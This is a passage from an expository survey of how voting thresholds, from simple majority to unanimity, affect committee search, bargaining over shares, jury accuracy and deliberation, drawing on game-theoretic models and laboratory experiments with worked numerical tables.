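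In theory, members should lower their standards as the search continues. A member under unanimity should accept the sixth option only if it is the best so far, but the thirtieth if it is among the top 11. From the 24th option onwards, members should generally be more lenient under unanimity than under simple majority, because a group that keeps vetoing options may end up with a poor one.

These results don't contradict the large-committee theory, because the experiment removed most of the disadvantages of unanimity. Searching was free, so the only drawback of delay was the risk of ending up with a worse option. Unanimous agreement among three members was hard to reach but feasible. The default was an ordinary option, not an empty post.

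Larger committees have less to gain from waiting when members' tastes are independent. If each member ranks 40 options, an option's average rank across three members typically differs from the midpoint of 20.5 by about 7 places, so some options are clearly better for the group than others. Across a hundred members, it typically differs by about 1 place, so even a long search would find hardly anything better than the first option.

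A small charge for searching could reverse the experiment's result. Groups under unanimity looked at ten more options than groups under simple majority and chose one that ranked two places higher. If every member had been charged the equivalent of more than about a fifth of a place for each extra option, simple majority would have done better.

In a second experiment, all three students had the same preferences, so perfect play would give an average rank of 3.3 at any q. The actual averages were 13.0 with q = 1, 6.6 with q = 2 and 4.8 with q = 3. The students' mistakes were mostly votes to stop too early. With q = 1, one such mistake ended the search, but under unanimity all three had to make it at once. The gap between two votes and three could be due to chance, so the safer conclusion is that requiring more than one vote protects a group from its members' impatience. People who searched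 alone averaged 6.4, about the same as the groups that needed two votes.

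## Bargaining over shares

When a group divides money, its members write the proposals themselves, so a member may vote no just to get a bigger share in the next proposal.

The standard model comes from David Baron and John Ferejohn's *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989). In each round, a randomly chosen member of a group of n proposes how to divide a sum of money. If at least q members, including the proposer, vote yes, the members receive the proposed shares. Otherwise the sum shrinks to δ times its size and the next round begins. If no proposal passes by the deadline, everyone gets nothing. The main measure of quality here is total benefit, the amount left to divide when the group agrees.

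With three members, 100 points and δ = 0.9, 90 points remain if the first proposal fails. Before the next proposer is drawn, all three members are in the same position, so each can expect 30 points on average from waiting and will accept no less. With q = 2, the proposer offers 30 to one member and nothing to the other, and keeps 70. With q = 3, the proposer offers 30 to both and keeps 40. Either way the proposer gets more than the 30 expected from waiting, so the first proposal passes.

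The same reasoning works for any group. Each member's minimum acceptable value is δ/n of the sum, and the proposer keeps 1 − (q − 1)δ/n, which is always more than δ/n because q can't be larger than n. In the committee of nine, with 90 points to divide and δ = 0.9, the proposer has to give 9 points to each other member whose vote is needed.

| Threshold q (n = 9) | Members offered 9 points | Members offered nothing | Points the proposer keeps |
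|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 54 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 45 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 36 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 27 |
| 9 | 8 | 0 | 18 |

In theory, then, the threshold changes who gets the money but causes no delay. It doesn't even change the price of a vote. A deadline makes no difference either. In the last round a proposer could take everything, since a refusal leaves everyone with nothing, but before the draw each member still expects a ninth of what is left. (All this assumes that members ignore what happened in earlier rounds. If they reward and punish one another for past votes, many other outcomes are possible.)

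### What groups do in the laboratory

Real groups often fail to agree at once, and they fail more often under unanimity. *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2013) reports an experiment in which 48 Oxford students divided £20 in groups of three, with δ = 0.9. Miller and Vanberg's later experiment, with groups of three and seven, used the same game with δ = 0.5. In both, every student wrote a proposal, the whole group voted on all of them, and a random draw picked the one that counted. The table shows how many first-round proposals had enough votes to pass.

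| Group | Left after a failed round (δ) | Passed under simple majority | Passed under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 members, first experiment | 90% | 87% | 70% |
| 3 members, second experiment | 50% | 88% | 74% |
| 7 members, second experiment | 50% | 75% | 67% |

The money lost to failed rounds depends on δ. In groups of three, when each failure halved the sum, first-round failures alone destroyed about 13% of the money under unanimity and 6% under simple majority. When each failure took a tenth, the losses were 3% and 1%.

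Unanimity can lower the passing rate because it needs more yes votes, or because it makes each member more likely to vote no. The 2013 data show both effects. Members accepted about 90% of offers above 31% of the sum under either rule. But when offered about 30%, the share the theory predicts, they rejected it 48% of the time under simple majority and 64% under unanimity.

Suppose a proposer offers 30% to each of the other two members, and they vote independently at those rates. Under simple majority, at least one accepts 77% of the time. If both had to accept and were just as willing to, the proposal would pass 27% of the time. With the lower willingness that students showed under unanimity, it would pass 13% of the time. Most of the fall comes from requiring both votes, and the remaining 14 points come from the students' lower willingness to accept.

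The gap in the experiment was much smaller, because proposers adapted. Under unanimity, 99% of them kept between 31% and 40% for themselves. Under simple majority they learned to leave one member out, and in the last ten games more than three quarters of proposals gave somebody nothing. Miller and Vanberg think this also explains the tougher voting under unanimity. A member who refuses an offer under simple majority may get nothing in the next one, but under unanimity the next proposer still needs that member's vote. Members gained little by refusing, however. In the 22 cases Miller and Vanberg could follow, members who had turned down an average of 28% received an average offer of 32% in the next round. If that was a share of the smaller sum, it was worth about 29% of the original.

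The second experiment gives weaker support for tougher voting under unanimity. Members accepted more offers below an equal share under unanimity than under simple majority, by 57% to 54% in groups of three and by 75% to 51% in groups of seven. Only one comparison points the other way. Under simple majority, two people in a group of three can exclude the third and take half each, and students in these groups accepted offers below half more often under that rule (74%) than under unanimity (57%). Once Miller and Vanberg controlled for the proposal, neither the voting rule nor the group's size made members clearly more likely to vote no. One possible reason is that a failed round now cost half the money instead of a tenth, so rejecting an offer to appear tough was more expensive.

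Proposers' restraint mattered more. Only about 46% of the proposals made under simple majority in groups of three would have passed if both responders had needed to vote yes. Under unanimity, 74% passed because proposers offered a decent share to everyone whose vote they needed, as they did in the groups of seven described earlier.

Proposers demanded far less than the theory predicts. With δ = 0.5, a proposer in a group of seven should be able to keep 76% under simple majority and 52% under unanimity. The most common demands were 25%, an equal split among four, and 15%, an almost equal split among seven. But proposers in groups of seven asked for more, relative to an equal share, than those in groups of three, which helps explain why larger groups failed more often.

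Buchanan and Tullock expected decision costs to rise faster with the threshold in large groups. In this experiment, the gap between the two rules was 14 percentage points in groups of three and 8 in groups of seven. This is modest evidence against their prediction, because there were only eight sessions and the effect of unanimity was significant only at the 10% level once the analysis allowed for similarities within a session.

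### Committing to a minimum share

A negotiator who can't back down is in a stronger position than one who can. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1950s that national representatives sometimes make public statements that leave them no room at home to make concessions. Buchanan and Tullock's holdouts need a similar commitment to be effective, because in the basic game a refusal isn't credible if the offer is worth more than waiting.

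Miettinen and Vanberg (2025), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, add such commitments to the Baron–Ferejohn game. In each round, every member names a share below which they will vote no. Each commitment binds with probability ρ, independently of the others, and otherwise fails, perhaps because new information gives the member an excuse to reconsider. Everybody sees whose commitments bind, a proposer is drawn, and the group votes. If the proposal fails, the sum shrinks and members make new commitments in the next round.

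Under simple majority, it is a bad idea for a member to commit to demanding a large share. A proposer who needs only some of the votes leaves out the members who demand the most, so each member has a reason to ask for slightly less than the others. This undercutting continues until nobody asks for more than waiting is worth to them, and the group agrees at once.

Under unanimity, no proposer can leave anyone out. Take three members, 100 points, δ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5. Each commits to 45 points, although three such shares add up to 136. If two or three commitments bind, there is no deal. If just one binds, that member gets 45, and the other two accept the 27 that waiting is worth to each of them. If none binds, the proposer gets the 45. The chance of a deal in each round is therefore

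(1 − ρ)³ + 3ρ(1 − ρ)² = 0.125 + 0.375 = 50%

and on average the group loses 9% of the sum through delay.

No member can do better by changing their own demand. If a member asks for more than 45, too little is left for the others to accept, even when their own commitments have failed. To make a deal possible when one other member's commitment holds, the member would have to lower their demand to 27, which they can expect from waiting anyway.

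Everyone could instead commit to 33 points, which would allow an immediate deal. But a member whose commitment fails would accept 30, leaving 3 points to spare for the proposer. Another member could try to capture them by asking for 37. That member gains if they are bound, aren't the proposer, and at least one other commitment fails. They lose if they are bound and both other commitments hold. For a bound member, the probability of gaining is ⅔(1 − ρ²) and the probability of losing is ρ², and the gain and loss are the same size. At ρ = 0.5 these probabilities are 50% and 25%, so asking for 37 is worthwhile. Equal demands are stable only if ρ is at least 0.63.

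When commitments usually hold, an efficient agreement is possible because betting that someone else's will fail is too risky. When they almost never hold, delay is inevitable but wastes very little. The losses are largest between these extremes, and also when commitments hold but members have settled into making excessive demands. With ρ = 0.9 and three members, such demands waste 78% of the sum.

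Larger groups do much worse under unanimity. A deal with equal demands is stable only if ρ is at least ((n − 1)/(2n − 1))^(1/(n − 1)). The remaining columns give the outcomes at ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 if every member makes the most aggressive demand.

| Members (q = n) | ρ needed for equal demands to be stable | Chance of a deal per round | Average rounds until a deal | Average part of the sum left |
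|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 50% | 2 | 91% |
| 5 | 82% | 19% | 5 | 70% |
| 7 | 88% | 6% | 16 | 40% |
| 9 | 91% | 2% | 51 | 17% |

A committee of nine with q = 8 would agree in the first round and keep the whole sum. Miettinen and Vanberg prove the same for every threshold below n, because members start undercutting one another once even one of them can be left out. They suggest that an all-but-one rule could give organisations such as the European Union much of the benefit of majority voting while giving up less protection for individual members.

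That probably overstates the benefit of requiring eight votes instead of nine. Members in the model make their commitments separately, but two members who made a pact could block every proposal under q = 8, just as one can under q = 9. Such alliances are common in groups that meet repeatedly. The model also excludes proposals that leave anyone worse off than the default, so it doesn't address the main reason for having a veto, which is to protect members from such proposals.

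The time between sessions matters because commitments can fail in the meantime. Suppose they fail at a steady rate and 61% survive a year. Three members who meet once a year can't sustain equal demands, because 61% is below the required 63%. If they meet every six months, 78% of commitments survive between sessions and equal demands become stable. Nine members would have to meet about every ten weeks.

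More frequent sessions make quick agreement possible but don't guarantee it. In a milder pattern, a single failed commitment is enough for a deal, and three members with this failure rate and a 3% annual discount rate lose only about 2% of the sum. The aggressive pattern is still possible, however, and it gets worse because all but one of the commitments must now fail within the same short interval. These results assume that members can make a fresh commitment before every session, however soon it comes. Quick follow-up meetings may weaken the position of a politician who needs months to stir up public opinion again.

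### Hiding how much one needs a deal

Failed talks may also leave some members much better off than others. Under unanimity, those members can demand more. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2018), in *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values*, show that a better fallback (the payoff if talks fail) always raises a member's expected payoff under unanimity. Under any lower threshold, it can reduce that expected payoff, because proposers avoid members who would require a larger share.

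This gives members a reason to exaggerate when the others can't see their fallback. *Legislative bargaining with private information* (Piazolo and Vanberg, 2025) models a group of three in which one member makes all the proposals and needs the votes of one or both of the others. Bargaining lasts at most two rounds and may break down after the first.

Suppose the proposer has 100 points to divide, and each of the other two members gets either 10 or 45 points if talks fail, but only they know which. Under unanimity, a member with a fallback of 10 can vote no in the first round to look like someone with 45. If the proposer believes the bluff, she has to offer 45 in the second round instead of 10. If the second round has a five-in-six chance of taking place, the bluff could be worth up to 39 points, so a first offer of 20 or 30 may not be enough. But members with a low fallback can't all bluff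 every time, because the proposer would then learn nothing from a no vote.

The same bluff is risky when q = 2, because a proposer who thinks that one member would accept 10 and the other needs 45 will offer 10 to the first and nothing to the second. Piazolo and Vanberg conclude that proposers must offer more for a vote under unanimity, even when the fallback is the same. The published article finds that delay and disagreement are more likely under unanimity, except in a narrow range of conditions.

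Piazolo and Vanberg also tested the model in a 2025 laboratory experiment. Under unanimity, members voted no to signal a high fallback, and groups agreed less often than under simple majority. Behaviour under simple majority only partly matched the theory, so the evidence for the bluff is stronger than the evidence that fear of exclusion prevents it.

Over-optimism can have a similar effect. Suppose three members are dividing 100 points and have one round left after this one, in which 90 points would remain and the proposer could take them all. Each member's true chance of being that proposer is one in three, but each believes it is one in two and so refuses anything below 45. With q = 2, today's proposer can give one member 45 and keep 55. With q = 3, giving both of the others 45 would leave only 10, so the proposer prefers to wait. Unanimity fails here because the three members together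 expect 135 points, whereas a majority has to satisfy only two of them, who together expect 90.

### Talking before the vote

The students in Miller and Vanberg's experiments could communicate only by proposing and voting. Agranov and Tergiman (2018), in *Communication in bargaining games with unanimity*, let group members talk before each proposal. Under unanimity, the delays disappeared and groups moved to equal shares, with no advantage for the proposer. Earlier work on simple majority had found that talking helps the proposer, because the other members compete for a place in the winning coalition.

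Prolonged discussion can put an agreement at risk, especially near a deadline. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, Merkel and Vanberg (2020) made each second of discussion raise the chance that the game would end before anyone could make a proposal. If it did, members received fixed payments that added up to less than the sum being divided. When these payments were equal, the voting rule made no clear difference to delay or breakdowns. When they were unequal, groups under unanimity talked for longer and broke down more often. An equal split is an obvious answer when everyone has the same fallback, but members with different fallbacks have something to argue about, and unanimity lets each of them keep arguing.

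### When the sum may grow

In all these games, delay only destroys value. But waiting is sometimes worthwhile, for example when a company's assets are recovering or a budget may increase next year. A majority can then agree too early.

Hülya Eraslan and Antonio Merlo proved in 2002 that unanimity is the only threshold that avoids this problem in general. The reason is easiest to see in an experiment based on their model, from *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman, 2024). Three members start with $24. Each time they fail to agree, there is a 20% chance that the game ends and everyone gets nothing. Otherwise, the next round's sum is $24 or $48 with equal probability.

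If the group always waits for the $48, the average value of reaching a new round, W, satisfies W = ½ × 48 + ½ × 0.8 × W, so W = $40. There is an 80% chance of reaching that round, so waiting is worth $32, or $10.67 per member. The group should therefore refuse to divide $24. But with q = 2, two members can take $12 each and leave the third with nothing. Compared with waiting, they gain $1.33 each and the group loses $8. Under unanimity, each member would need at least $10.67, which $24 cannot cover, so the group waits.

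More generally, a coalition of q members will settle if the sum on the table is at least q/n of the value of waiting. The committee of nine would settle for as little as 56% of that value with q = 5 and 89% with q = 8. It would require the full value only with q = 9. Members settle for less because anyone who turns down a place in today's coalition may be left out of the next one.

The experiment had six treatments. Groups decided by simple majority or unanimity, and the $24 they were dividing either never grew or could grow to $48 or $96. The 288 students played twelve games each in groups of three. Members could chat before the proposal, and the proposer could delay instead of making one. In the $96 treatments, waiting is worth $64, so even two members can do better by waiting. The table gives the share of groups that did not divide the $24 in the first round, and the average amount a group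 earned.

| Possible larger sum | Rule | Predicted delay | Actual delay | Predicted earnings | Actual earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $48 | Simple majority | 0% | 52% | $24 | $26.50 |
| $48 | Unanimity | 100% | 83% | $32 | $26.13 |
| $96 | Simple majority | 100% | 76% | $64 | $47.13 |
| $96 | Unanimity | 100% | 96% | $64 | $56.25 |

Groups waited more often under unanimity in both the $48 and the $96 treatments, although the theory implies this only for the $48 ones. Groups earned about $9 more under unanimity when the sum could quadruple, but no more when it could double.

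Part of the disappointing result at $48 was bad luck. Agranov and colleagues note that the 20% chance of termination ended bargaining for groups under unanimity more often than expected, even allowing for how often they delayed. At the observed rates of delay and rejection, groups with average luck would have earned about $29 under unanimity and $27 under simple majority. This gap of about $2 is still much smaller than the predicted $8, mainly because half of the groups under simple majority waited, contrary to the theory.

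Members waited partly because they shared more equally than the theory assumes. A proposer who intends to divide $24 three ways gets only $8, less than the $10.67 that waiting is worth. Members also faced less risk of being excluded from later agreements than in the model.

The extra patience under unanimity came largely from the voters. In the $48 treatments, proposers chose to delay about half the time under either rule. Agranov and colleagues found in their 2020 working paper that when proposers did offer a division of the $24, groups rejected it 58% of the time under unanimity and 7% under simple majority. In about half of those rejections under unanimity, and in 77% in the $96 treatment, a single member's no vote blocked the deal and protected the whole group's earnings.

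Under unanimity, groups often rejected even equal three-way splits of the $24 when the sum could grow, so they weren't objecting to unfair shares. They accepted 97% of these splits when the sum could never grow, but only 57% when it could double and 35% when it could quadruple. Under simple majority, groups accepted at least 96% in all three cases.

Once the larger sum arrived, groups rarely turned it down under either rule. When the sum stayed at $24 throughout, 95% of games under unanimity and 98% under simple majority ended in agreement. Unanimity did not produce the costly holdouts seen in Miller and Vanberg's experiments, perhaps because members could talk to one another. They were also in identical positions and knew the exact odds of a larger sum. If members disagreed about those odds, they would have more trouble telling whether a colleague was rightly waiting for a larger sum or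 holding out for a bigger share.

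## Finding the correct answer

Unlike people dividing money, who disagree because each wants more of it, jurors, or doctors deciding whether to operate, may want exactly the same outcome and disagree only about the facts. The quality of such a group's decision depends on whether it is correct.

The oldest result is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose each member independently picks the right one of two options with probability p. If p is above one half, a simple majority is right more often than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. With p = 0.7, a majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three, 90% in a group of nine and 98% in a group of 25. If p is below one half, the majority becomes less likely to be right as the group grows.

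If each answer needs more than a simple majority, the group can also deadlock. Suppose the committee of nine must decide whether Ada holds the licence the job requires. Each member is right 70% of the time, they vote once without talking, and each answer needs q votes.

| Threshold q (n = 9, p = 0.7) | Right | Wrong | Deadlocked | Right, among decisions reached | Committees needed if a new one replaces each that deadlocks |
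|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 90% | 1 |
| 6 | 73% | 3% | 25% | 97% | 1.3 |
| 7 | 46% | 0.4% | 53% | 99% | 2.1 |
| 8 | 20% | 0.04% | 80% | 99.8% | 5.1 |
| 9 | 4% | 0.002% | 96% | 99.95% | 25 |

Each extra vote required turns the closest decisions into deadlocks, and those decisions are the least reliable. If each member is right with probability p and the winning side leads by d votes, the odds that it is right are (p/(1 − p))ᵈ to 1. When p is 0.7, a 5–4 vote is right 70% of the time, which is no better than asking one member. A 6–3 vote is right 93% of the time and a 7–2 vote 99%.

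Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Raising the threshold from five votes to six replaces every 5–4 decision with the default, so it helps only if the default is worth more than 0.7. Raising it from six to seven helps only if the default is worth more than 0.93, and from seven to eight only if it is worth more than 0.986.

A default can be worth that much if the group, or another one like it, gets a second chance. That is the position after a mistrial in the 49 US states that, by Povilonis's count, require unanimity for either verdict in serious criminal cases. The last column of the table shows what fresh committees would cost. With q = 7 about two committees would be enough, and the answer would be right 99% of the time. Unanimity would use up 25 of them for less than one extra point of accuracy. (Real juries hang far less often than this, because they talk before they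 vote.)

### When agreement is weak evidence

All these figures depend on the members making their mistakes independently. *When Consensus Acquits* points out that the standard theory rests on the same assumption, which makes the number of votes for conviction a full summary of the evidence. The paper studies the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. Otherwise, the court needed a bare majority to acquit and a majority of two to convict.

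A small change to the example shows why acquitting on a unanimous vote can make sense. If the nine members err independently, a 9–0 vote is right about 2,000 times for every time it is wrong. Now suppose that in one case out of twenty somebody has bribed or misled the whole committee, and that this is as likely to push it towards the wrong answer as the right one. A 9–0 vote is then right only about five times for every two times it is wrong. An 8–1 vote is still right about 377 times for every time it is wrong, because a dissent means that the whole committee was not bribed or misled.

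A group that raises q to be more certain should therefore first ask whether its members could all be wrong for the same reason. If they could, the last few votes add much less certainty than the table suggests. This doesn't justify a general rule against unanimous verdicts.

### Voting against one's own evidence

The table also assumes *sincere voting*, in which each member votes for the answer that their own evidence supports. Writers on juries long took this for granted, since members who all want the right answer have no obvious reason to vote differently.

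They may have one if they think about when their votes matter. A member is *pivotal* when their vote changes the outcome, given how the others vote. Suppose the nine members are jurors who think guilt and innocence equally likely before the trial. Each receives a private signal, an impression of the evidence that is right 70% of the time. The jury convicts if all nine vote guilty and acquits otherwise.

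The vote of a juror with a signal of innocence changes the verdict only if the other eight have voted guilty. If those eight voted sincerely, there are eight signals of guilt and one of innocence, and the probability of guilt is 99.7%. The juror should therefore vote guilty despite their own signal. But all nine jurors can reason this way, and if they do, their votes no longer reveal their signals, so a juror can't infer guilt from the other eight votes.

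The trouble arises when the threshold doesn't match the certainty that the members want. If they want to be 90% sure before convicting, they need at least six signals of guilt out of nine. With q = 6, a juror is pivotal when five of the others have voted guilty and three have not. If the juror's own signal points to guilt, the signals are 6–3 and the probability of guilt is 93%. If it points to innocence, they are 5–4 and the probability is 70%. Each juror therefore does best to vote sincerely. Under unanimity, sincere voting would be best only if the jurors wanted to be more than 99.7% sure.

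Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, proved that when members share the same aims, sincere voting is rational only if no other threshold would do better with sincere votes. Austen-Smith and Banks had shown in 1996 that the reverse holds if all members are equally good judges, but it can fail if some are better judges than others.

In an example from Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, a group of three includes an expert who is always right. The other two are each right 70% of the time. If all three vote for the answer they believe is correct, a simple majority is right 91% of the time, because it fails only when both non-experts are wrong. But if one non-expert always votes yes and the other always votes no, their votes cancel out and the expert decides every case correctly. If only one of them ignored their own signal, the group would do worse than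 if everyone voted sincerely.

### Convicting the innocent

Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer worked out the consequences for juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). In their model, jurors can't all vote guilty regardless of the evidence, because a juror would then learn nothing from being pivotal and would go back to following their own signal. In the stable outcome, jurors with a signal of guilt vote guilty, and jurors with a signal of innocence vote guilty with some probability σ between 0 and 1.

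Let s be the *standard of proof*, the probability of guilt at which jurors are indifferent between convicting and acquitting. A pivotal juror with a signal of innocence must be exactly at that point, or they would always vote one way. This fixes σ:

((1 − p)/p) × ((p + (1 − p)σ)/((1 − p) + pσ))ⁿ⁻¹ = s/(1 − s)

The first fraction on the left is the odds of guilt that the juror's own signal implies. The second compares how often another juror votes guilty when the defendant is guilty and when he or she is innocent. It appears n − 1 times because all the other jurors have voted guilty.

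Suppose a jury of twelve must be unanimous to convict, each juror's signal is right 80% of the time, and the standard of proof is 90%. If everyone votes sincerely, a pivotal juror with a signal of innocence can infer that the other eleven have signals of guilt, which makes the odds of guilt about a million to one. The equation gives σ = 0.58, so more than half of the jurors with a signal of innocence vote guilty. Sincere voting would be rational in this jury if seven votes were enough to convict.

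| Rule for convicting (n = 12, p = 0.8) | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, if jurors voted sincerely | almost none | 93% |
| Unanimity, with strategic voting | 0.7% | 65% |
| Seven votes, sincere voting | 0.4% | 2% |

Unanimity makes a jury more likely than a simple majority does to convict the innocent and to acquit the guilty, even though it is usually defended as a way to protect the innocent by letting some guilty people go free.

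Under unanimity, enlarging the jury does not help. As n grows, σ rises towards 1, and this jury still convicts about 0.8% of innocent defendants and acquits 70% of guilty ones. If the required share of votes is anything below unanimity, both errors shrink towards zero in large juries. With a 90% threshold, for example, jurors adapt their strategy and the group still has enough votes to tell guilt from innocence.

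In theory, voting in turn doesn't solve the problem, even though later jurors can see earlier votes. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which compares simultaneous and sequential voting in the laboratory, cites a proof by Dekel and Piccione (2000) that the same predictions hold when members vote one after another. A pivotal juror's reasoning already takes the others' votes as given, so seeing them adds nothing.

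### Mistrials and straw votes

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, one juror's refusal to convict leads to an acquittal, whereas in an American court it leads to a mistrial. Unlike American jurors, theirs also never talk to each other. Coughlan (2000) changed each assumption in turn in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* and found that, under fairly general conditions, sincere voting was rational again and unanimity made fewer errors than any other rule.

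The possibility of a mistrial gives each juror a second way to be pivotal. Suppose the twelve jurors above must be unanimous for either verdict. A juror with a signal of innocence can now turn a conviction into a mistrial by voting not guilty when the other eleven vote guilty, or turn an acquittal into a mistrial by voting guilty when the other eleven vote not guilty.

For a juror with a signal of innocence, the second case is four times as likely as the first, because the defendant is four times as likely to be innocent as guilty. So the juror should vote not guilty, unless a mistrial is more than four times as harmful for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one. The reverse holds for a juror with a signal of guilt. The private signal matters again because the juror no longer knows which way the others have leaned.

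This reply works well for the 49 states that require unanimity both to convict and to acquit. It doesn't help a group with a one-way rule, where a proposal fails if it falls one vote short. Coughlan's defence also depends on the outcome being tolerable when the group fails to agree. Twelve sincere jurors with p = 0.8 who voted once would all agree only 7% of the time, so a system that relied on mistrials alone to keep jurors honest would need an average of more than fourteen trials for every verdict.

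His other change was to let jurors hold a *straw vote*, a nonbinding show of hands, before the real one. If everyone votes sincerely in it, all the jurors learn how many signals point each way. Jurors with the same standard of proof then want the same verdict, so they all vote for it whatever the threshold. A group of nine with p = 0.7 that wants to be right as often as possible will be right 90% of the time with any q from 5 to 9, and will never deadlock.

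The weak point is the assumption that members will want the same verdict once they share what they know. Suppose the nine signals split 5–4 for guilt, so that the probability of guilt is 70%. A juror who requires a probability of 60% wants to convict, and one who requires 90% doesn't. If the lenient juror holds one of the four signals of innocence, he can persuade the strict juror by reporting it as a signal of guilt, which makes the split look like 6–3. A sensible strict juror will therefore stop believing straw votes.

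Unanimity can make this worse. If a juror who wants to convict admits a doubt, every colleague gains a reason to refuse, and under unanimity one refusal blocks the conviction. Feddersen came to this view, saying in Chen's (2002) profile, *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity seemed to promote discussion less well than some people had thought.

### Votes and discussion in the laboratory

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the strategic voting and the straw vote in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Students in groups of three or six guessed which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Each student privately drew one ball, whose colour matched the jar 70% of the time, and then voted. One jar represented guilt, and choosing it required either a simple majority or a unanimous vote, depending on the rule being tested.

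Under unanimity, theory predicts that students whose ball suggests innocence will vote guilty 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% of the time in groups of six. They actually did so 36% and 48% of the time. Under simple majority in groups of three, where it is best to vote according to one's ball, only about 6% voted against it. Students had evidently understood that an innocent vote was a veto under unanimity, though those in groups of six voted guilty less often than predicted.

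That shortfall changed the outcome. In theory, unanimous groups should convict an innocent defendant 14% of the time with three members and 19% with six. In the experiment, unanimity led to fewer wrongful convictions than simple majority, as the traditional view holds and contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction. A few voters who persist in voting sincerely are enough to cause this, because any one of them can block a conviction under unanimity. The experiment therefore supports the theory's predictions about individual votes better than its predictions about verdicts.

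When a straw vote came first, most students reported their ball honestly and then took the result into account in the binding vote. However, a straw vote conveys only one bit of information per person, while real groups can argue.

In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011), Goeree and Yariv had groups vote by simple majority, two thirds or unanimity, either in silence or after a chance to message one another freely. They also varied whether the members shared the same interests or some of them favoured one answer whatever the facts.

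The theory predicts that a silent committee of nine, with p = 0.7 and equal concern about both kinds of mistake, is right 90% of the time under simple majority. If one answer needs all nine votes and the other is the default, strategic voters choose the first in 20% of the cases where it is false and reject it in 48% of the cases where it is true, so they are right 66% of the time. If members pool their signals, the committee is right 90% of the time under both rules.

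In Goeree and Yariv's experiment, the thresholds led to clearly different outcomes when members voted without discussion. Discussion shrank these differences and improved decisions at every threshold. Members mostly messaged the whole group and told the truth about their signals, even when their interests conflicted and theory gives some of them a reason to lie. Their chat messages predicted the group's choice well.

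Honesty was easy in this experiment because the sums were small, talk was free, and nobody had to admit a mistake in front of colleagues. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the large harm from unanimity in silent votes does not carry over to groups that can discuss the facts. For such groups, the threshold matters more through its effect on how long they talk.

### Deliberation as gathering evidence

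Most groups gather evidence as they go, by hearing witnesses, commissioning tests or arguing, and after each round they must decide whether they know enough. Kalven and Zeisel's 1966 study of American juries found that juries deliberated longer after longer trials, which suggests that deliberation is partly about working through evidence.

*Deliberating Collective Decisions* (Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2018) models this as a repeated vote. In each period, every member votes for one of two options or for more information. The group stops when q members back the same option. New evidence is public, so members always agree on how likely each option is to be right. They differ in how much they mind each kind of mistake and in how patient they are.

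In a simplified version, one new piece of evidence arrives per round and points the right way 70% of the time. A member votes for an option once the evidence for it leads by a certain number of pieces. Of the nine members, two want a lead of one, three want a lead of two, two want three and two want four. With q = 5, the group stops once five members vote for the same option, which takes a lead of two. With q = 7 it takes a lead of three, and with q = 9 a lead of four. When the group stops at a lead of k, the odds that its choice is correct are (0.7/0.3)ᵏ to 1, as in a single vote.

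| Threshold q (n = 9) | Right, no deadline | Average rounds, no deadline | Right within 8 rounds | Wrong within 8 rounds | Deadlocked after 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 3.4 | 82% | 15% | 3% |
| 7 | 93% | 6.4 | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| 9 | 97% | 9.3 | 59% | 2% | 39% |

Without a deadline, a higher threshold makes decisions slower but more accurate. Chan and colleagues prove this in their model, and also prove that more diverse preferences and more patient members have the same effect. The best threshold depends on how much value is lost with each round. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, unanimity is the best of these three thresholds when each round subtracts 0.01, seven votes when it subtracts 0.02, and simple majority when it subtracts 0.03.

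A deadline of eight rounds (T = 8) reverses the order. Unanimity then gives the fewest right answers as well as the fewest wrong ones, because the group often runs out of time. Members who saw the deadline coming would probably settle for smaller leads, as search committee members lower their standards, and this would reduce the gap.

A group can set separate thresholds for ending the discussion and for choosing an option, as a parliament does when it needs three fifths to close a debate and half to pass the bill. In the 2015 version of *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, raising either threshold makes the process longer and the decision more accurate.

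### One impatient member

In the simplified version, members keep their demands fixed. In the full model they respond to one another, and this makes simple majority fragile. The argument comes from an earlier paper that the 2018 article absorbed, Chan and Suen (2012), *Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?*

Suppose four of the nine members lean towards yes, four lean towards no, and all eight would like to hear more. The ninth is so impatient that they will vote for whichever option looks slightly better at the moment. If a decision needs five votes (q = 5), either camp can win at once by adding the ninth member's vote to its own four.

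Members of the no camp now worry that if the next piece of evidence favours yes, the yes camp and the impatient member may adopt yes immediately, long before the evidence justifies it. This makes waiting less valuable to them, so they become willing to settle for no on weaker evidence. The yes camp reasons the same way, and each camp's haste gives the other more reason to hurry. If everyone expects a quick decision, the group can decide almost at once, although eight of its nine members wanted to wait.

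With q = 6, one impatient member and a camp of four are no longer enough to start the race. Each higher threshold requires more impatient members to start one. Very patient members have much less influence. A member who wants overwhelming evidence can hold up the group only if the group needs that member's vote, and at q = 8 it doesn't. A single such member can prolong the discussion without end only under unanimity.

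A threshold one or two votes below unanimity therefore protects a group from both extremes. James Madison made part of this argument in *The Federalist*, granting that a supermajority might be an obstacle to "hasty and partial measures", though he preferred simple majority for other reasons.

The result distinguishes gathering evidence from searching for better candidates. In a search, a committee member who will accept anyone makes the others a little less choosy but does not end the search, because nothing the committee learns later will make it reconsider a candidate it has rejected. In deliberation, the same impatient member can back either option at any time, and both camps know this.

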